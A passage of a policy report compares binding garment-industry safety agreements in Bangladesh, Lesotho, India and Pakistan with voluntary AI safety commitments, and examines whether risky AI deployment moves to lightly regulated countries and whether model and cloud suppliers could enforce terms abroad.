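So few companies signed that the sizes of these effects are uncertain, though their direction is fairly clear. Ahlquist and Mosley attribute them mainly to reputation. Campaigners target companies that shoppers recognise, and shareholders notice when a scandal lowers the share price. An unknown wholesaler gains little by joining, and it may still benefit if other companies pay for safer Bangladeshi factories and this reduces the stigma of the "Made in Bangladesh" label.

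Instead of signing, a well-known company could protect its name by ending production in Bangladesh, as the Walt Disney Company decided to do.

The Alliance's members were supposed to account for most of North America's clothing imports from Bangladesh. In customs records, however, Ahlquist and Mosley could trace only 13% of the shipments by weight to Alliance members and 4% to Accord members. These are minimum figures, because some importers disguise their names in customs filings and the search captured only about 40% to 50% of the trade by value. The programmes also inspected a larger share of production than their members bought, because a factory could make clothes for signatories and non-signatories on the same floor. Even so, many companies importing from Bangladesh had joined neither programme.

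### The fear of American courts

Gap's fear of American courts makes more sense as a worry about injury claims than about disputes under the Accord. An injured worker might sue in the United States and use the contract as proof that the brand had accepted responsibility for the building. Loblaws escaped the Rana Plaza claim partly because the judge found that it had no control over the workers' employer. A brand that had promised to make the factory carry out repairs would find that defence harder to use. American courts also allow large group claims, often before a jury, so even a weak case can be expensive to fight.

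American companies avoided the Accord but were no less likely than others to join the Alliance, which gave outsiders no right to sue. This fits the explanation that they feared lawsuits. But unlike the Alliance, the Accord also gave unions a say in running it, and Ahlquist and Mosley suggest that European companies are more used to sharing decisions with unions. The customs data cannot show whether American companies were avoiding lawsuits or unions.

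American companies have since signed contracts that involve both. Levi Strauss, The Children's Place and Kontoor Brands, which owns Wrangler and Lee, did so in Lesotho in 2019. Gap, which had refused in 2012 and 2013, signed one in India in 2022. Each contract covered a single supplier, so the companies could estimate the cost. The Accord covered every factory a brand used in Bangladesh and set no limit on repair spending. Gap may have cared more about this difference in cost than about the principle of being bound.

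### Lesotho

The Lesotho agreements followed an investigation, not a fatal accident. Between 2017 and 2019, the Worker Rights Consortium interviewed workers from the Taiwanese company Nien Hsing's factories in Maseru, the capital. According to DW, the investigators learned that managers had coerced women into sex by threatening their jobs. The factories made jeans for Levi's, Wrangler and The Children's Place, so the investigators could name brands that shoppers knew.

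In August 2019 three unions and two women's rights organisations signed agreements with the brands and Nien Hsing. According to the Worker Rights Consortium, each brand made its business with Nien Hsing conditional on the supplier's cooperation with a worker-led programme against harassment. Unlike factory owners in Bangladesh, the supplier had also signed, so it was bound by its own promises.

*Holding the powerful to account*, a London School of Economics summary of Pauline Jerrentrup's doctoral research there, reports that 6,159 people attended the programme's training in 2021 and 2022. A helpline took 404 calls, and investigators completed 81 cases.

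Then most of the factories closed. Khausela (2023), in *Lesotho*, reports that Nien Hsing shut one subsidiary in 2022, cutting 1,500 jobs, and two more that year, cutting another 5,400. These closures eliminated more than two-thirds of the roughly 10,000 jobs the agreements had covered. C&Y Garments, one of the closed companies, was among those the Worker Rights Consortium had investigated. A fourth factory cut its staff to ten days' work a month in 2023.

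Khausela attributes the closures to weak demand, mainly in the United States, while Jerrentrup finds that the brands stopped ordering from the factories after they signed. Both could be right, since a brand selling fewer jeans has to cut orders somewhere. The agreements may not have caused the cuts, but they did not prevent them. Levi Strauss and Kontoor did not answer when the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre asked them about the closures in 2024. Lesotho's other factories have also had trouble, and mass layoffs were reported there in March 2026. Business & Human Rights Centre's *Lesotho* links those layoffs to uncertainty about American tariffs and trade preferences.

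### Dindigul

In January 2021 a supervisor at Natchi Apparel, a garment factory in the Dindigul district of southern India, murdered Jeyasre Kathiravel, a 20-year-old worker and union member. She and many of her colleagues were Dalits, members of the castes at the bottom of India's traditional hierarchy.

Reaching an agreement took more than a year. In April 2022 the Tamil Nadu Textile and Common Labour Union, a local union led by Dalit women, signed a contract with the factory's owner, Eastman Exports. The union and two campaign groups signed a second contract with H&M, which sends disputes to arbitration, and Gap and PVH signed similar ones later that year. If Eastman breaks its promises, the brands must impose "business consequences" until it complies, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *India*.

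The United States also put pressure on Eastman by banning imports from the factory over signs of forced labour. Customs officials lifted the ban after finding that the agreement had fully dealt with the problem, according to Global Labor Justice's *GLJ Investor Guidance on Dindigul Agreement* (2025). The ban therefore reinforced the agreement, since Eastman could regain its American market by carrying out what it had promised the union.

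Global Labor Justice, an American campaign group that signed the agreement, reports more than 200 complaints by the second year, all resolved. Most concerned ordinary matters such as poor ventilation. Jerrentrup gives similar figures, with 76% of the harassment complaints settled within two weeks. Researchers at Cornell University also judged the agreement a success, but were unsure whether the same terms would work elsewhere. Cornell's *India* (2025) notes that workers already trusted the union because it had helped women facing domestic violence in their villages before it entered the factory.

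The workforce at the covered factories shrank here too, by 34%, as orders declined, according to Ecotextile News' *Agreement curbs GBVH but will brands return*. Global Labor Justice refers to "sourcing requirements" in the brands' commitments, but these were evidently too weak to keep orders steady. The brands may have been distancing themselves from a factory known for a murder, as the French importers linked to Rana Plaza probably did. The agreement was due to expire in 2025 unless the brands renewed it, and it is unclear whether they did.

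Jerrentrup concludes that such agreements need binding promises from companies to keep buying. The Accord included such a promise, but it lasted only two years. In Lesotho and Dindigul, workers gained a way to stop abuse at factories that were losing their customers.

### Pakistan

Brands and unions agreed on a factory safety contract for Pakistan in December 2022, ten years after the Ali Enterprises fire, and it took effect on 1 January 2023. The fire gave them a strong reason to act, but the immediate trigger was the 2021 International Accord, whose signatories had promised to expand it to other countries.

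The contract is between the two global union federations and more than 140 brands, according to Just Style. It is legally binding on the brands, and factories must meet fire, electrical, structural and boiler standards. Inspectors had visited 351 factories by March 2026, according to IndustriALL's *Thirteen years on*.

Brands renewed the Pakistan Accord without the pressure of a new disaster. International Accord's *Brands and Trade Unions Extend Pakistan Accord for Continued Worker Safety Improvements* (2026) reports that more than 100 brands had re-signed by 3 February and others were still getting internal approval. The agreement runs to the end of 2026 and then renews automatically until the end of 2029.

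Pakistan is the best evidence that a binding agreement can spread without a new disaster. But the Pakistan agreement extended one that a disaster had created, so the brands already had a contract, a secretariat and experience of what the programme cost. The Bangladesh negotiations will be a harder test, and IndustriALL's general secretary, Atle Høie, worries that brands will treat them as "an opportunity to water it down".

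The cases suggest that a disaster is neither necessary nor sufficient to make companies sign. Workers in Lesotho got an agreement after an investigation, while no new companies signed after the deaths at Tazreen. In Bangladesh, Lesotho and India, campaigners could name the brands that bought from the factory, and a union was ready to sign. There is only one case of dozens of competing companies signing without an existing agreement to build on, and it followed more than 1,100 deaths.

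### What AI companies have promised

AI companies have mostly made the kind of promise Gap preferred in 2012, in which the company sets its own rules and can change them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which nobody can enforce through arbitration. Each company promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below limits it would set itself.

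A company can easily withdraw such a promise. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had pledged to pause development if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and critics held this against it in a public statement that November, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026). Anthropic reasoned that if one developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace.

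That is a serious argument, and a brand could have said much the same in 2012 about paying for repairs that its competitors avoided. The unions responded with the four-buyer threshold, so that no company had to run the programme alone. AI developers could do the same with a contract that commits them to pause or to withhold a model only once enough of their rivals have signed. A company that objects only to acting alone would have little reason to refuse. But the threshold persuaded no other companies before Rana Plaza, so it may deal with that objection, but it doesn't give companies a reason to sign.

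Anthropic also voluntarily delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay on 30 November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He said the company wanted the time to improve security and alignment, the work of making models behave as people intend, and that no incident had prompted the decision. The delay is real, as the Alliance's inspections were, but Anthropic chose its length, and no outsider would have a claim if the company started early.

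No AI incident appears to have produced a safety contract that outsiders can enforce against a developer or deployer. One reason may be that harm from AI is often spread across many users and can be hard to trace to one company's product. Unions and campaign groups also have no finished contract ready, so if an AI system killed a large number of people next month, developers could offer their existing safety policies unopposed by any alternative. Walmart and its partners were in a similar position in December 2012, except that the unions already had a rival text.

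Judging by the American import data, the AI companies most likely to sign would be large and well known, with shareholders to reassure. Several of the leading developers fit that description. But a stock-market listing raised an importer's chance of joining the voluntary Alliance far more than its chance of joining the Accord, so investor pressure alone might well produce another voluntary programme. Private importers unknown to shoppers were the least likely to join either. Their nearest equivalent in AI is a small company that deploys an open-weight model under its own name, and it would not be affected by a threat to a famous brand's reputation.

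## Whether risky AI deployment moves to lightly regulated countries

Most garment production stayed in Bangladesh after 2013, probably because few countries could match its capacity and low wages. An AI system is much easier to move. A deployer can serve residents of a strictly regulated country from abroad. It can send the human work behind the system to another country, or run trials where officials are less likely to object. With an open-weight model, it can run the system wherever it has computers. All of this has happened, but it is hard to say how often, because AI services leave no equivalent of the French customs records that tracked clothing orders.

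### Clearview AI and the fines it ignored

Clearview AI, an American company, copies photos of faces from websites and social media, converts each face into a set of numbers and sells searches of the resulting database to police forces and security agencies. An officer uploads a picture and gets back similar faces, with links to the pages they came from. The company claims to hold more than 60 billion photos.

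European regulators fined Clearview under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which covers foreign companies that monitor the behaviour of people in the EU. Between March 2022 and September 2024, Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million and the Netherlands €30.5 million, according to PPC Land's *Criminal charges filed against Clearview AI after regulatory fines fail*. France also ordered the company to delete French residents' data, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay.

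Clearview neither challenged these decisions nor obeyed them, according to noyb, an Austrian privacy group that has filed complaints against the company. noyb is an opponent, but the Dutch regulator evidently also expected trouble getting Clearview to comply. When it announced its fine, its chairman said the regulator would investigate whether it could hold Clearview's managers personally liable.

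Clearview did contest its fine in Britain. The ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025) reports that the Information Commissioner, the British privacy regulator, fined the company £7.5 million in May 2022. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the Commissioner had no power to do so, but the Upper Tribunal reversed that ruling in October 2025. Its decision, *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025), holds that collecting and sorting people's data by machine for later use can count as monitoring, even if no human is watching. It also holds that the law covers a company whose processing relates to monitoring by its clients.

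Clearview took the case to the Court of Appeal in October 2026. It argues that its technology does not monitor behaviour and that an order to delete data could end its business, according to *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026). It also argues that work for foreign police falls outside British law, according to *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026). The campaign group Privacy International replied that only governments, not their contractors, can claim that kind of protection.

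Even if Britain ultimately wins, it might not collect the money, because American courts have traditionally declined to enforce other governments' penalties. A union that wins an arbitration is in a better position, since the New York Convention requires American courts to enforce most foreign awards. But arbitration binds only companies that agreed to it, and Clearview would have had little reason to agree.

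Regulators had more success with customers. Meyer (2021) reported in Fortune that Clearview said it had never had a contract with an EU customer and was not available to any. Sweden's regulator had found that year that Swedish police had used the app illegally, so some officers must have used it without a contract. The Dutch regulator has since warned Dutch organisations to expect heavy fines if they use Clearview. European law therefore seems to have kept the product from most European buyers, but it has not removed Europeans' faces from the database.

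Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025) reports that noyb tried a different approach on 28 October 2025, asking Austrian prosecutors to pursue Clearview and its executives under a criminal provision of Austrian privacy law. A conviction could mean prison, which would matter mostly to executives who travel to Europe.

Fines take a long time to collect, even from companies with European headquarters. *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that Ireland's regulator has levied about €4.5 billion in fines but collected barely €20 million, because a court must confirm each fine before the company has to pay. Unlike companies with no presence in Europe, Google and Meta have offices and revenue there that a court can eventually reach.

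### Facebook's moderators

Of all the work around AI, content moderation most resembles clothing manufacturing, although it is not itself a risky AI deployment. In both, a famous company buys labour from a supplier in a poorer country, and the harm falls on the supplier's workers. In Nairobi, staff at Sama, which also labels data for training AI, reviewed violent and sexual posts for Facebook's owner, Meta.

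Daniel Motaung, a former moderator, sued Sama and Meta in Kenya in May 2022, alleging human trafficking, union-busting and poor mental health support. In January 2023, Sama announced that it would stop moderating content. Context, a news site, reported that Sama wanted to focus on data labelling. In a history of the Kenyan lawsuits, however, the scholar Nothias attributes the closure to Meta. In March, 183 moderators sued over their dismissal. They said Meta had told its next contractor, Majorel, not to hire them.

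The Kenyan court found that Meta was the moderators' true employer, partly because they worked in Facebook's own software. It ordered Sama to keep paying them and Meta to provide psychiatric care. Foxglove, a British legal group that supports the workers who are suing, says in *Meta has transplanted Facebook content moderation to Ghana* (2025) that Meta left Kenya instead of obeying. In December 2023, the court refused to hold Meta in contempt.

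In April 2025 journalists found the moderation work in Accra, Ghana. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Social media moderators' lives are getting worse* (2025) says that Meta had kept the new contractor and its location secret, and that lawyers who visited called the conditions the worst they had seen in six years. The contractor, Teleperformance, which had bought Majorel, said it paid more than double Ghana's minimum wage and ran a wellbeing programme. Meta said it required its contractors to provide counselling and to pay above the local industry standard.

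The timing strongly suggests that the lawsuits drove the move. There is less evidence that Ghana's rules are weaker, and a Ghanaian lawyer working with Foxglove expects her country's courts to enforce them. Kenya, unlike Ghana, had a judge who had already ruled against Meta. Even if a country has good labour law, a company can gain a few years by moving there if nobody there has sued it yet.

The Kenyan cases against Meta continued after the review work left Nairobi. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal let both moderators' suits proceed. In a third suit, two Ethiopians accuse Meta of amplifying hate speech during the Tigray war. *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) reports that the High Court accepted that case because Facebook's review centre was operating in Nairobi when they filed it. Sama stopped the work three months after the filing, so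 a claimant who had waited until summer could not have relied on the centre. In Motaung's case, the judge relied on the fact that Meta offers its products to Kenyans and earns advertising money from them, which is harder to move than a review centre.

Sama's plan to leave Kenya also led the president, William Ruto, to offer outsourcing companies protection from the courts. Sama had taken its legal trouble to Ruto, as Atieno, Chukunzira and Saba (2026) describe in *Inside Kenya's Hidden Deals with Big Tech*. He later said that the company had planned to move to Uganda, according to The Standard's *Ruto's push to protect Big Tech sparks constitutional showdown*. TIME reported that he promised a law to stop people suing outsourcing companies in Kenya. TechCabal's *Kenya proposes new law to hold outsourcing firms liable for employee claims* describes the bill quite differently, as making those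 companies answerable to their workers.

Similar disputes arise in countries with stricter rules. *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Telus, Meta's contractor in Barcelona, laid off 2,062 workers in 2025 when its contract ended. More than half had begun legal action over pay discrimination, and a minority union calls the layoffs retaliation, though the main unions had agreed to the terms. *1,100 face job losses as Meta severs ties with Kenyan content moderator* (Kamau, 2026) reports that Meta also ended its remaining contract with Sama in April 2026, eliminating more than 1,100 jobs. Neither article reports where the work went.

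### Trials where officials allow them

The clearest case of a company moving a risky trial is Uber's move from California to Arizona, within one country. In December 2016 Uber put self-driving cars on the streets of San Francisco without the permit California required. Within days the state cancelled the cars' registrations, and Uber sent them to Arizona, whose governor had publicly invited them. In March 2018 one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she was crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona.

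The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, attributed the crash mainly to the car's safety driver, who was looking at a phone. It also listed Uber's poor safety procedures and Arizona's insufficient oversight as contributing causes. The crash killed a resident of Arizona, which had welcomed a trial that California refused. Nobody can know whether the same car would have killed someone in California, but a permit system would have given officials a reason to examine Uber's safety procedures first.

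There is less evidence that companies move risky AI deployment across national borders to avoid regulation. World, formerly Worldcoin, scans people's irises to prove that they are human, and it recruited many early users in poorer countries such as Kenya and Indonesia. In May 2025 Kenya's High Court ruled that the company had broken the country's data protection law and ordered it to delete Kenyans' biometric data. But World was also scanning people in Europe, and it could recruit cheaply where small payments were worth more to people, so weak rules may have had little to do with its choice of countries.

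### Open-weight models

In January 2025 Italy's privacy regulator ordered the Chinese developer DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and the DeepSeek app disappeared from Italian app stores. But DeepSeek had already published the weights of its R1 model, and other companies, including the American search company Perplexity, were running their own copies. The order still achieved its purpose, because the regulator objected to personal data going to DeepSeek. If it had objected to what the model could do, it would have had to find every copy.

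A developer's own terms are also hard to enforce abroad. Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibits military use. In 2024 Chinese researchers, some from army institutes, described a military intelligence tool they had built on Llama. Meta said the use was unauthorised, but the company had no practical way to stop it.

No deployer moved to another country to escape a rule in either case. Open weights make moving unnecessary, because a small company in Milan could run a forbidden system on its own computers, and the authorities would have to discover it before they could enforce the rule. Such a company is more like the unregistered workshops in Dhaka than a factory that moves abroad.

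### Companies that comply everywhere, or stay away

The legal scholar Anu Bradford argues in *The Brussels Effect* (2020) that strict rules often spread instead of driving business away. A company that sells in Europe has to meet European standards there, and may find it cheaper to meet them everywhere than to make two versions. In 2018, for example, Microsoft offered the main GDPR rights to its customers worldwide.

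Bradford's argument requires that a company want access to the strict market and that separate versions be expensive, which helps to explain the cases above. Clearview says it has no European customers, which would leave Europe no sales to block. When separate versions are cheap, companies make them. In 2018 Facebook changed its terms so that about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America no longer had contracts with its Irish company. This took them out of the GDPR's reach without any physical move.

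A developer usually trains an AI model once, so a rule about training tends to affect every country where the model is sold. A filter on the model's output can differ by country. In January 2026, after users of Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X, had made sexualised images of real people, X combined a restriction for all users with one that varied by country. It announced that Grok's account would stop editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing for any user, but it blocked the creation of other such images only where they were illegal.

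Other companies withhold or delay a product in the strict market. Meta's licences for its multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, exclude people and companies based in the EU, though Europeans may use products that others have built with them. Apple launched its AI features in the EU months after the United States, blaming the EU's competition rules. In these cases Europe's rules kept a product from Europeans or delayed it, and the product was not necessarily dangerous.

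Withholding a product is better for the strict country than what Clearview did, because residents get the protection their legislators intended, but it does not protect people elsewhere. If a company withdraws an unsafe medical chatbot from Germany and keeps selling it in Nigeria, the activity has grown faster where rules are weaker. This is relocation even though the company has moved nothing.

### What the EU AI Act covers

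The AI Act, the EU's main AI law, applies to a company anywhere in the world that places an AI system on the EU market or puts one into service there. It also applies to deployers based in the EU, and to foreign providers and deployers if people use the system's output in the EU. A company that moved its medical chatbot from Paris to a country with no AI law and kept advising French patients would still have to comply.

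Enforcing that duty is harder. Foreign providers of high-risk systems must appoint a representative in the EU so that regulators have someone to deal with. A provider that appoints nobody breaks the law, but the regulator then has no one in the EU to fine.

The EU has tried to get round this with its newest prohibition. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that make sexual or intimate images of real people without their consent, and those that produce child sexual abuse material. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. On the day the ban took effect, the European Commission also demanded that Google, Apple and Meta explain how such apps reach users through their services and what they have done about it. Many of the apps' makers may be as hard to fine as Clearview, but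 the app stores have European revenue to lose. An app store is the nearest thing in AI to a harbour, but the ban cannot depend on stores alone because people can also reach these tools through websites.

The Act's first prohibitions took effect in February 2025 and its duties on general-purpose models in August 2025. In June 2026 the European Parliament voted 423 to 57 for the package that added the new ban. The package also postponed the duties on high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, which had been due in August 2026. The Commission's proposal set December 2027 as the latest date for most of these duties and August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Until these duties apply, the rules most relevant to a risky deployer have little force even inside Europe.

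The EU's AI Act does not restrict exports of systems that it bans within the EU. Its prohibitions cover selling, supplying and using a system in the EU, so a European company could build a banned system, such as one for social scoring, and sell it to a government elsewhere. European companies have sold comparable technology before. Amnesty International's *Out of Control* (2020) found that the French company Morpho, now Idemia, won a 2015 contract to supply face recognition equipment to the Shanghai police. A separate EU regulation requires export licences for some surveillance technology, but the requirement depends on a list of items and on warnings about particular buyers, not on the AI Act's prohibitions.

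The same focus on the EU market may limit the Act's effect on Clearview. The Act bans AI systems that build face recognition databases by copying photographs indiscriminately from the internet, as Clearview does. But if Clearview builds its database in the United States and none of its search results reach Europe, it is doubtful that the ban applies. The GDPR would still apply, because it covers companies that monitor people in Europe, wherever their customers are.

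### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry published a draft list of 23 AI technologies that would need export licences, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) reports that the draft covers deploying a restricted model overseas but not giving foreigners access through a website, app or programming interface. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and new open-source exports would go through simplified licensing.

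Suppose a Chinese company wants to offer a restricted model to hospitals in Indonesia. It needs a licence to install the model on servers in Jakarta, but not to keep it in Shanghai and let the hospitals connect over the internet, though the patients face the same risk. The controls also don't cover a hospital that downloads an older open-weight Chinese model.

The ministry said that one aim was to prevent misuse and that most AI technology would remain freely exportable. The exemptions suggest that the draft is mainly meant to keep valuable technology in China, since a rule to protect foreign patients would have to cover access over the internet. Exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until a final list takes effect, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

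Europe controls what enters its market, and China proposes to control some of what leaves the country. Neither set of rules would stop a Chinese or European company from offering a dangerous service over the internet to people in a third country, so that country would have to protect its own residents.

### Laws without regulators

Many poorer countries have written rules that they cannot yet apply. Bangladesh's draft AI policy for 2026 to 2030 sorts systems into four levels of risk, much as the EU does. It bans social scoring and real-time biometric surveillance in public places, and requires impact assessments for high-risk systems. Chowdhury and Das (2026), in *Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce*, count seven planned regulatory bodies, plus an independent oversight committee with court-like powers.

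*Bangladesh's AI Moment* (Wasif, 2026) reports that the agency meant to coordinate all this was not yet operating in January, and that the policy gave no date for setting it up. The oversight committee needs an Act of Parliament, which nobody had drafted. Wasif adds that an earlier national AI strategy, from 2019 and 2020, produced almost nothing. Chowdhury and Das, both former Bangladeshi civil servants, expect the planned data authority to start with about a dozen officials on loan from another department, most with no background in machine learning. Bangladesh has no AI inspectorate, whereas it had some factory inspectors before Rana Plaza, though far too few.

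Other countries have similar gaps. Ghana, where Meta's moderation work went, launched an AI strategy in 2023, but its cabinet did not approve the strategy until February 2026, and the promised office had not opened by April. Rwanda's policy needs about $76.5 million over five years, of which $1.2 million had been raised by 2023. Indonesia's 2020 strategy called for an ethics council that still did not exist. Even in the EU, only eight of the 27 members had formally named their enforcement bodies by the August 2025 deadline.

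Companies also sometimes help write the rules. Google contributed $2.1 million to developing Nigeria's 2025 AI strategy. Chowdhury and Das say that a Google report guided the strategy and recommended putting cloud services first, which benefits Google's cloud business.

A weak regulator doesn't automatically attract risky deployment, because a company selling AI services also needs customers who can pay. Bangladesh drew garment factories because its labour was cheap, but it has an income of about $2,800 a head, rural internet use of 38% and few models that work well in Bengali, so it is not an obvious place to sell a risky medical chatbot. The danger is greater with trials and data collection, which depend more on participants than on paying customers.

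Some governments with few AI institutions can still act quickly when a product causes obvious harm. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok in January 2026, within days of the reports about sexualised images and before X announced its restrictions. Both restored access within weeks. A telecoms ministry can block a well-known website by ordering internet providers to do it, but these countries lack the specialist regulators needed to find out whether a hospital's diagnostic system misreads scans.

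### What governments have agreed

The main binding treaty on AI is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, which opened for signature in September 2024 and which Bangladesh's draft policy promises to ratify. Governments that ratify it must ensure that their use of AI, and its use by companies acting for them, respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For other private companies, each government may either apply the convention's duties directly or take "other appropriate measures". Members report to a conference of the parties, but the convention has no inspectors or court of its own. Ratifying it could oblige Bangladesh to oversee AI, but the convention would not provide the staff to do so.

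The principles that most national AI policies borrow from, including the OECD's AI principles and UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, are not legally binding. The United Nations scientific panel on AI, which the General Assembly set up in 2025, assesses evidence but does not make rules.

The newest body is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, describes the agreement as a treaty and the organisation as an intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai. Such a treaty binds member states to the organisation's charter. Whether the organisation could also bind them to a standard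 for AI systems depends on the powers the charter gives it, and Xinhua's one-sentence announcement mentioned none. The organisation might still become a place where poorer countries agree on common requirements for the AI services they buy.

Port inspection works without a treaty because each country could already hold a ship in its own port. An AI equivalent would need governments that can already examine and block AI systems. Most of the countries Chowdhury and Das describe have no regulator that can examine these systems.

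## Whether suppliers of models and computing could enforce terms abroad

A country with no AI regulator might still get some protection from the companies its deployers depend on. A clinic in Dhaka that offers patients a medical chatbot probably rents the model from a foreign developer. The model runs on a cloud company's servers, which probably contain Nvidia chips. If the developer, the cloud company and the chip maker had all signed a binding agreement, they could threaten to cut the clinic off, much as the Accord's brands threatened factories.

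### Sellers in place of buyers

Clothing brands pay their factories, so a brand that drops a factory places its order somewhere else. In AI, the deployer pays the developer. A developer that drops a deployer loses a paying customer, perhaps to a rival, so it has the same reason to be lenient as an auditor paid by the factory.

A developer that offers its model over the internet handles every request on computers it controls or rents, so it can detect some kinds of abuse without sending anyone abroad. But it can't tell from the requests whether a doctor checks the answers before patients read them.

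Institutions that buy AI services are closer to the brands' position, because they pay the deployer and can leave. Governments can write conditions into their purchases. Since January 2025, banks in the EU have had to include audit and termination rights in their contracts with technology suppliers. Insurers could refuse to cover a deployer that ignores a standard, though in late 2025 several American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude AI claims. The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published voluntary guidance on AI in September 2025. Some countries already govern AI mainly through such channels. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that a quarter of the legal instruments it examined cover a single sector, in areas such as financial supervision and public procurement.

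Institutional buyers can't impose terms on an app that sells directly to patients, and some buyers want fewer restrictions. In February 2026 the US Defense Department demanded that Anthropic lift contract terms barring the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and the department moved to label it a supply-chain risk. OpenAI reached an agreement with the department almost immediately and said its contract kept similar limits.

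### When a deployer would comply

How much a threat to cut off supply is worth depends on what the deployer can fall back on. The condition below is an illustration with invented figures, not a finding from any study. A deployer that cares only about money complies if

p × L ≥ c − s

where c is the cost of complying, s is the help it gets for complying, p is the chance that the signatories find and punish a breach, and L is what it loses if they cut it off.

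Suppose the rules would cost a chatbot company $400,000, mostly to pay doctors to review answers. The table shows three situations.

| | c − s | p | L | p × L | Complies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No good substitute, no help | $400,000 | 0.5 | $2 million | $1 million | Yes |
| Open-weight model keeps 90% of the value, no help | $400,000 | 1 | $200,000 | $200,000 | No |
| Same open-weight model, $300,000 of help | $100,000 | 0.5 | $200,000 | $100,000 | Only just |

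With no good substitute, the company would comply even if the chance of punishment were only one in five. If it can switch to an open-weight model that preserves 90% of the value, its loss from punishment falls to $200,000, and no inspection rate is enough because even certain punishment would not deter it. If the chance of punishment is 50%, the threat fails when the substitute preserves more than 60% of the value.

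Help of $300,000 is just enough to restore compliance, so the company would gain by cheating if the chance of punishment fell to 0.4. The help must also depend on compliance, since a company that keeps the money either way has no reason to change. Signatories could offer help that doesn't come with an open-weight model, such as testing or liability cover. That would also raise L, because a deployer that lost its supplier would lose the help.

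In the Accord, s was the brands' help with repairs under clause 22, and the brands gave little of it. Factories still made most of the repairs, partly because L was large, since a factory that refused could lose every signatory brand at once. An AI agreement with a small L could not work with so little help. Giving $300,000 to each of 1,000 deployers would cost $300 million, whereas the Accord's staff and inspections cost about $11 million a year.

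The condition leaves out reputation, conscience and the local law, all of which can make a deployer behave better than the arithmetic suggests.

### How good the substitutes are

Open-weight models are months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its index of general capability. The gap was eight points, similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in hacking skills at six to seven months. *How far behind are open models?* compares scores on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. The private figure is probably more reliable, since developers can tune a model to questions they have seen.

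L depends on which abilities a deployer needs, as well as on how many months open-weight models lag behind closed ones. If a medical chatbot needs only abilities that closed models reached two years ago, an open-weight model can do the job today, and L is little more than the cost of switching. Only deployers that need the newest abilities lose much, and only until open-weight models catch up. Supplier pressure might therefore delay a dangerous use by several months, which would help if a regulator used the time.

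Rival suppliers cause a similar problem. In July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that on the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 and the stronger Claude Fable 5 on 12. Moonshot chose the benchmarks, but a deployer with an ordinary product does not need the best model on every test.

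A single company outside the agreement also matters more in AI than in clothing. A factory that lost the Accord's brands had to replace all their orders, and one non-signatory customer could rarely buy that much. A deployer needs only one model, so one supplier that hasn't signed can replace all those that have.

Supporters of supplier agreements can reply that many companies do not run open-weight models themselves. Epoch's data include Chinese open-weight models hosted by two American companies, Fireworks and Together. If such hosts signed, a deployer that switched to an open-weight model on their servers would still have a supplier that could cut it off. The agreements would also need terms for weights that developers release themselves, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. But a deployer can run a small enough model without a host. In 2025 Epoch found that models that can run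 on consumer graphics chips reach the performance of frontier models within a year or less.

### Terms of use and account bans

Developers and cloud companies already cut off customers who break their terms. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it had banned a criminal who used its coding tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. The next month it barred companies more than half owned by firms from countries it does not serve, including China, wherever those companies operate. A Chinese company can therefore no longer get legitimate access through a subsidiary in Singapore.

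Enforcing that rule is harder. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, including Moonshot, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models on more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The accusation comes from a competitor, but it suggests that a determined customer can evade a ban for some time.

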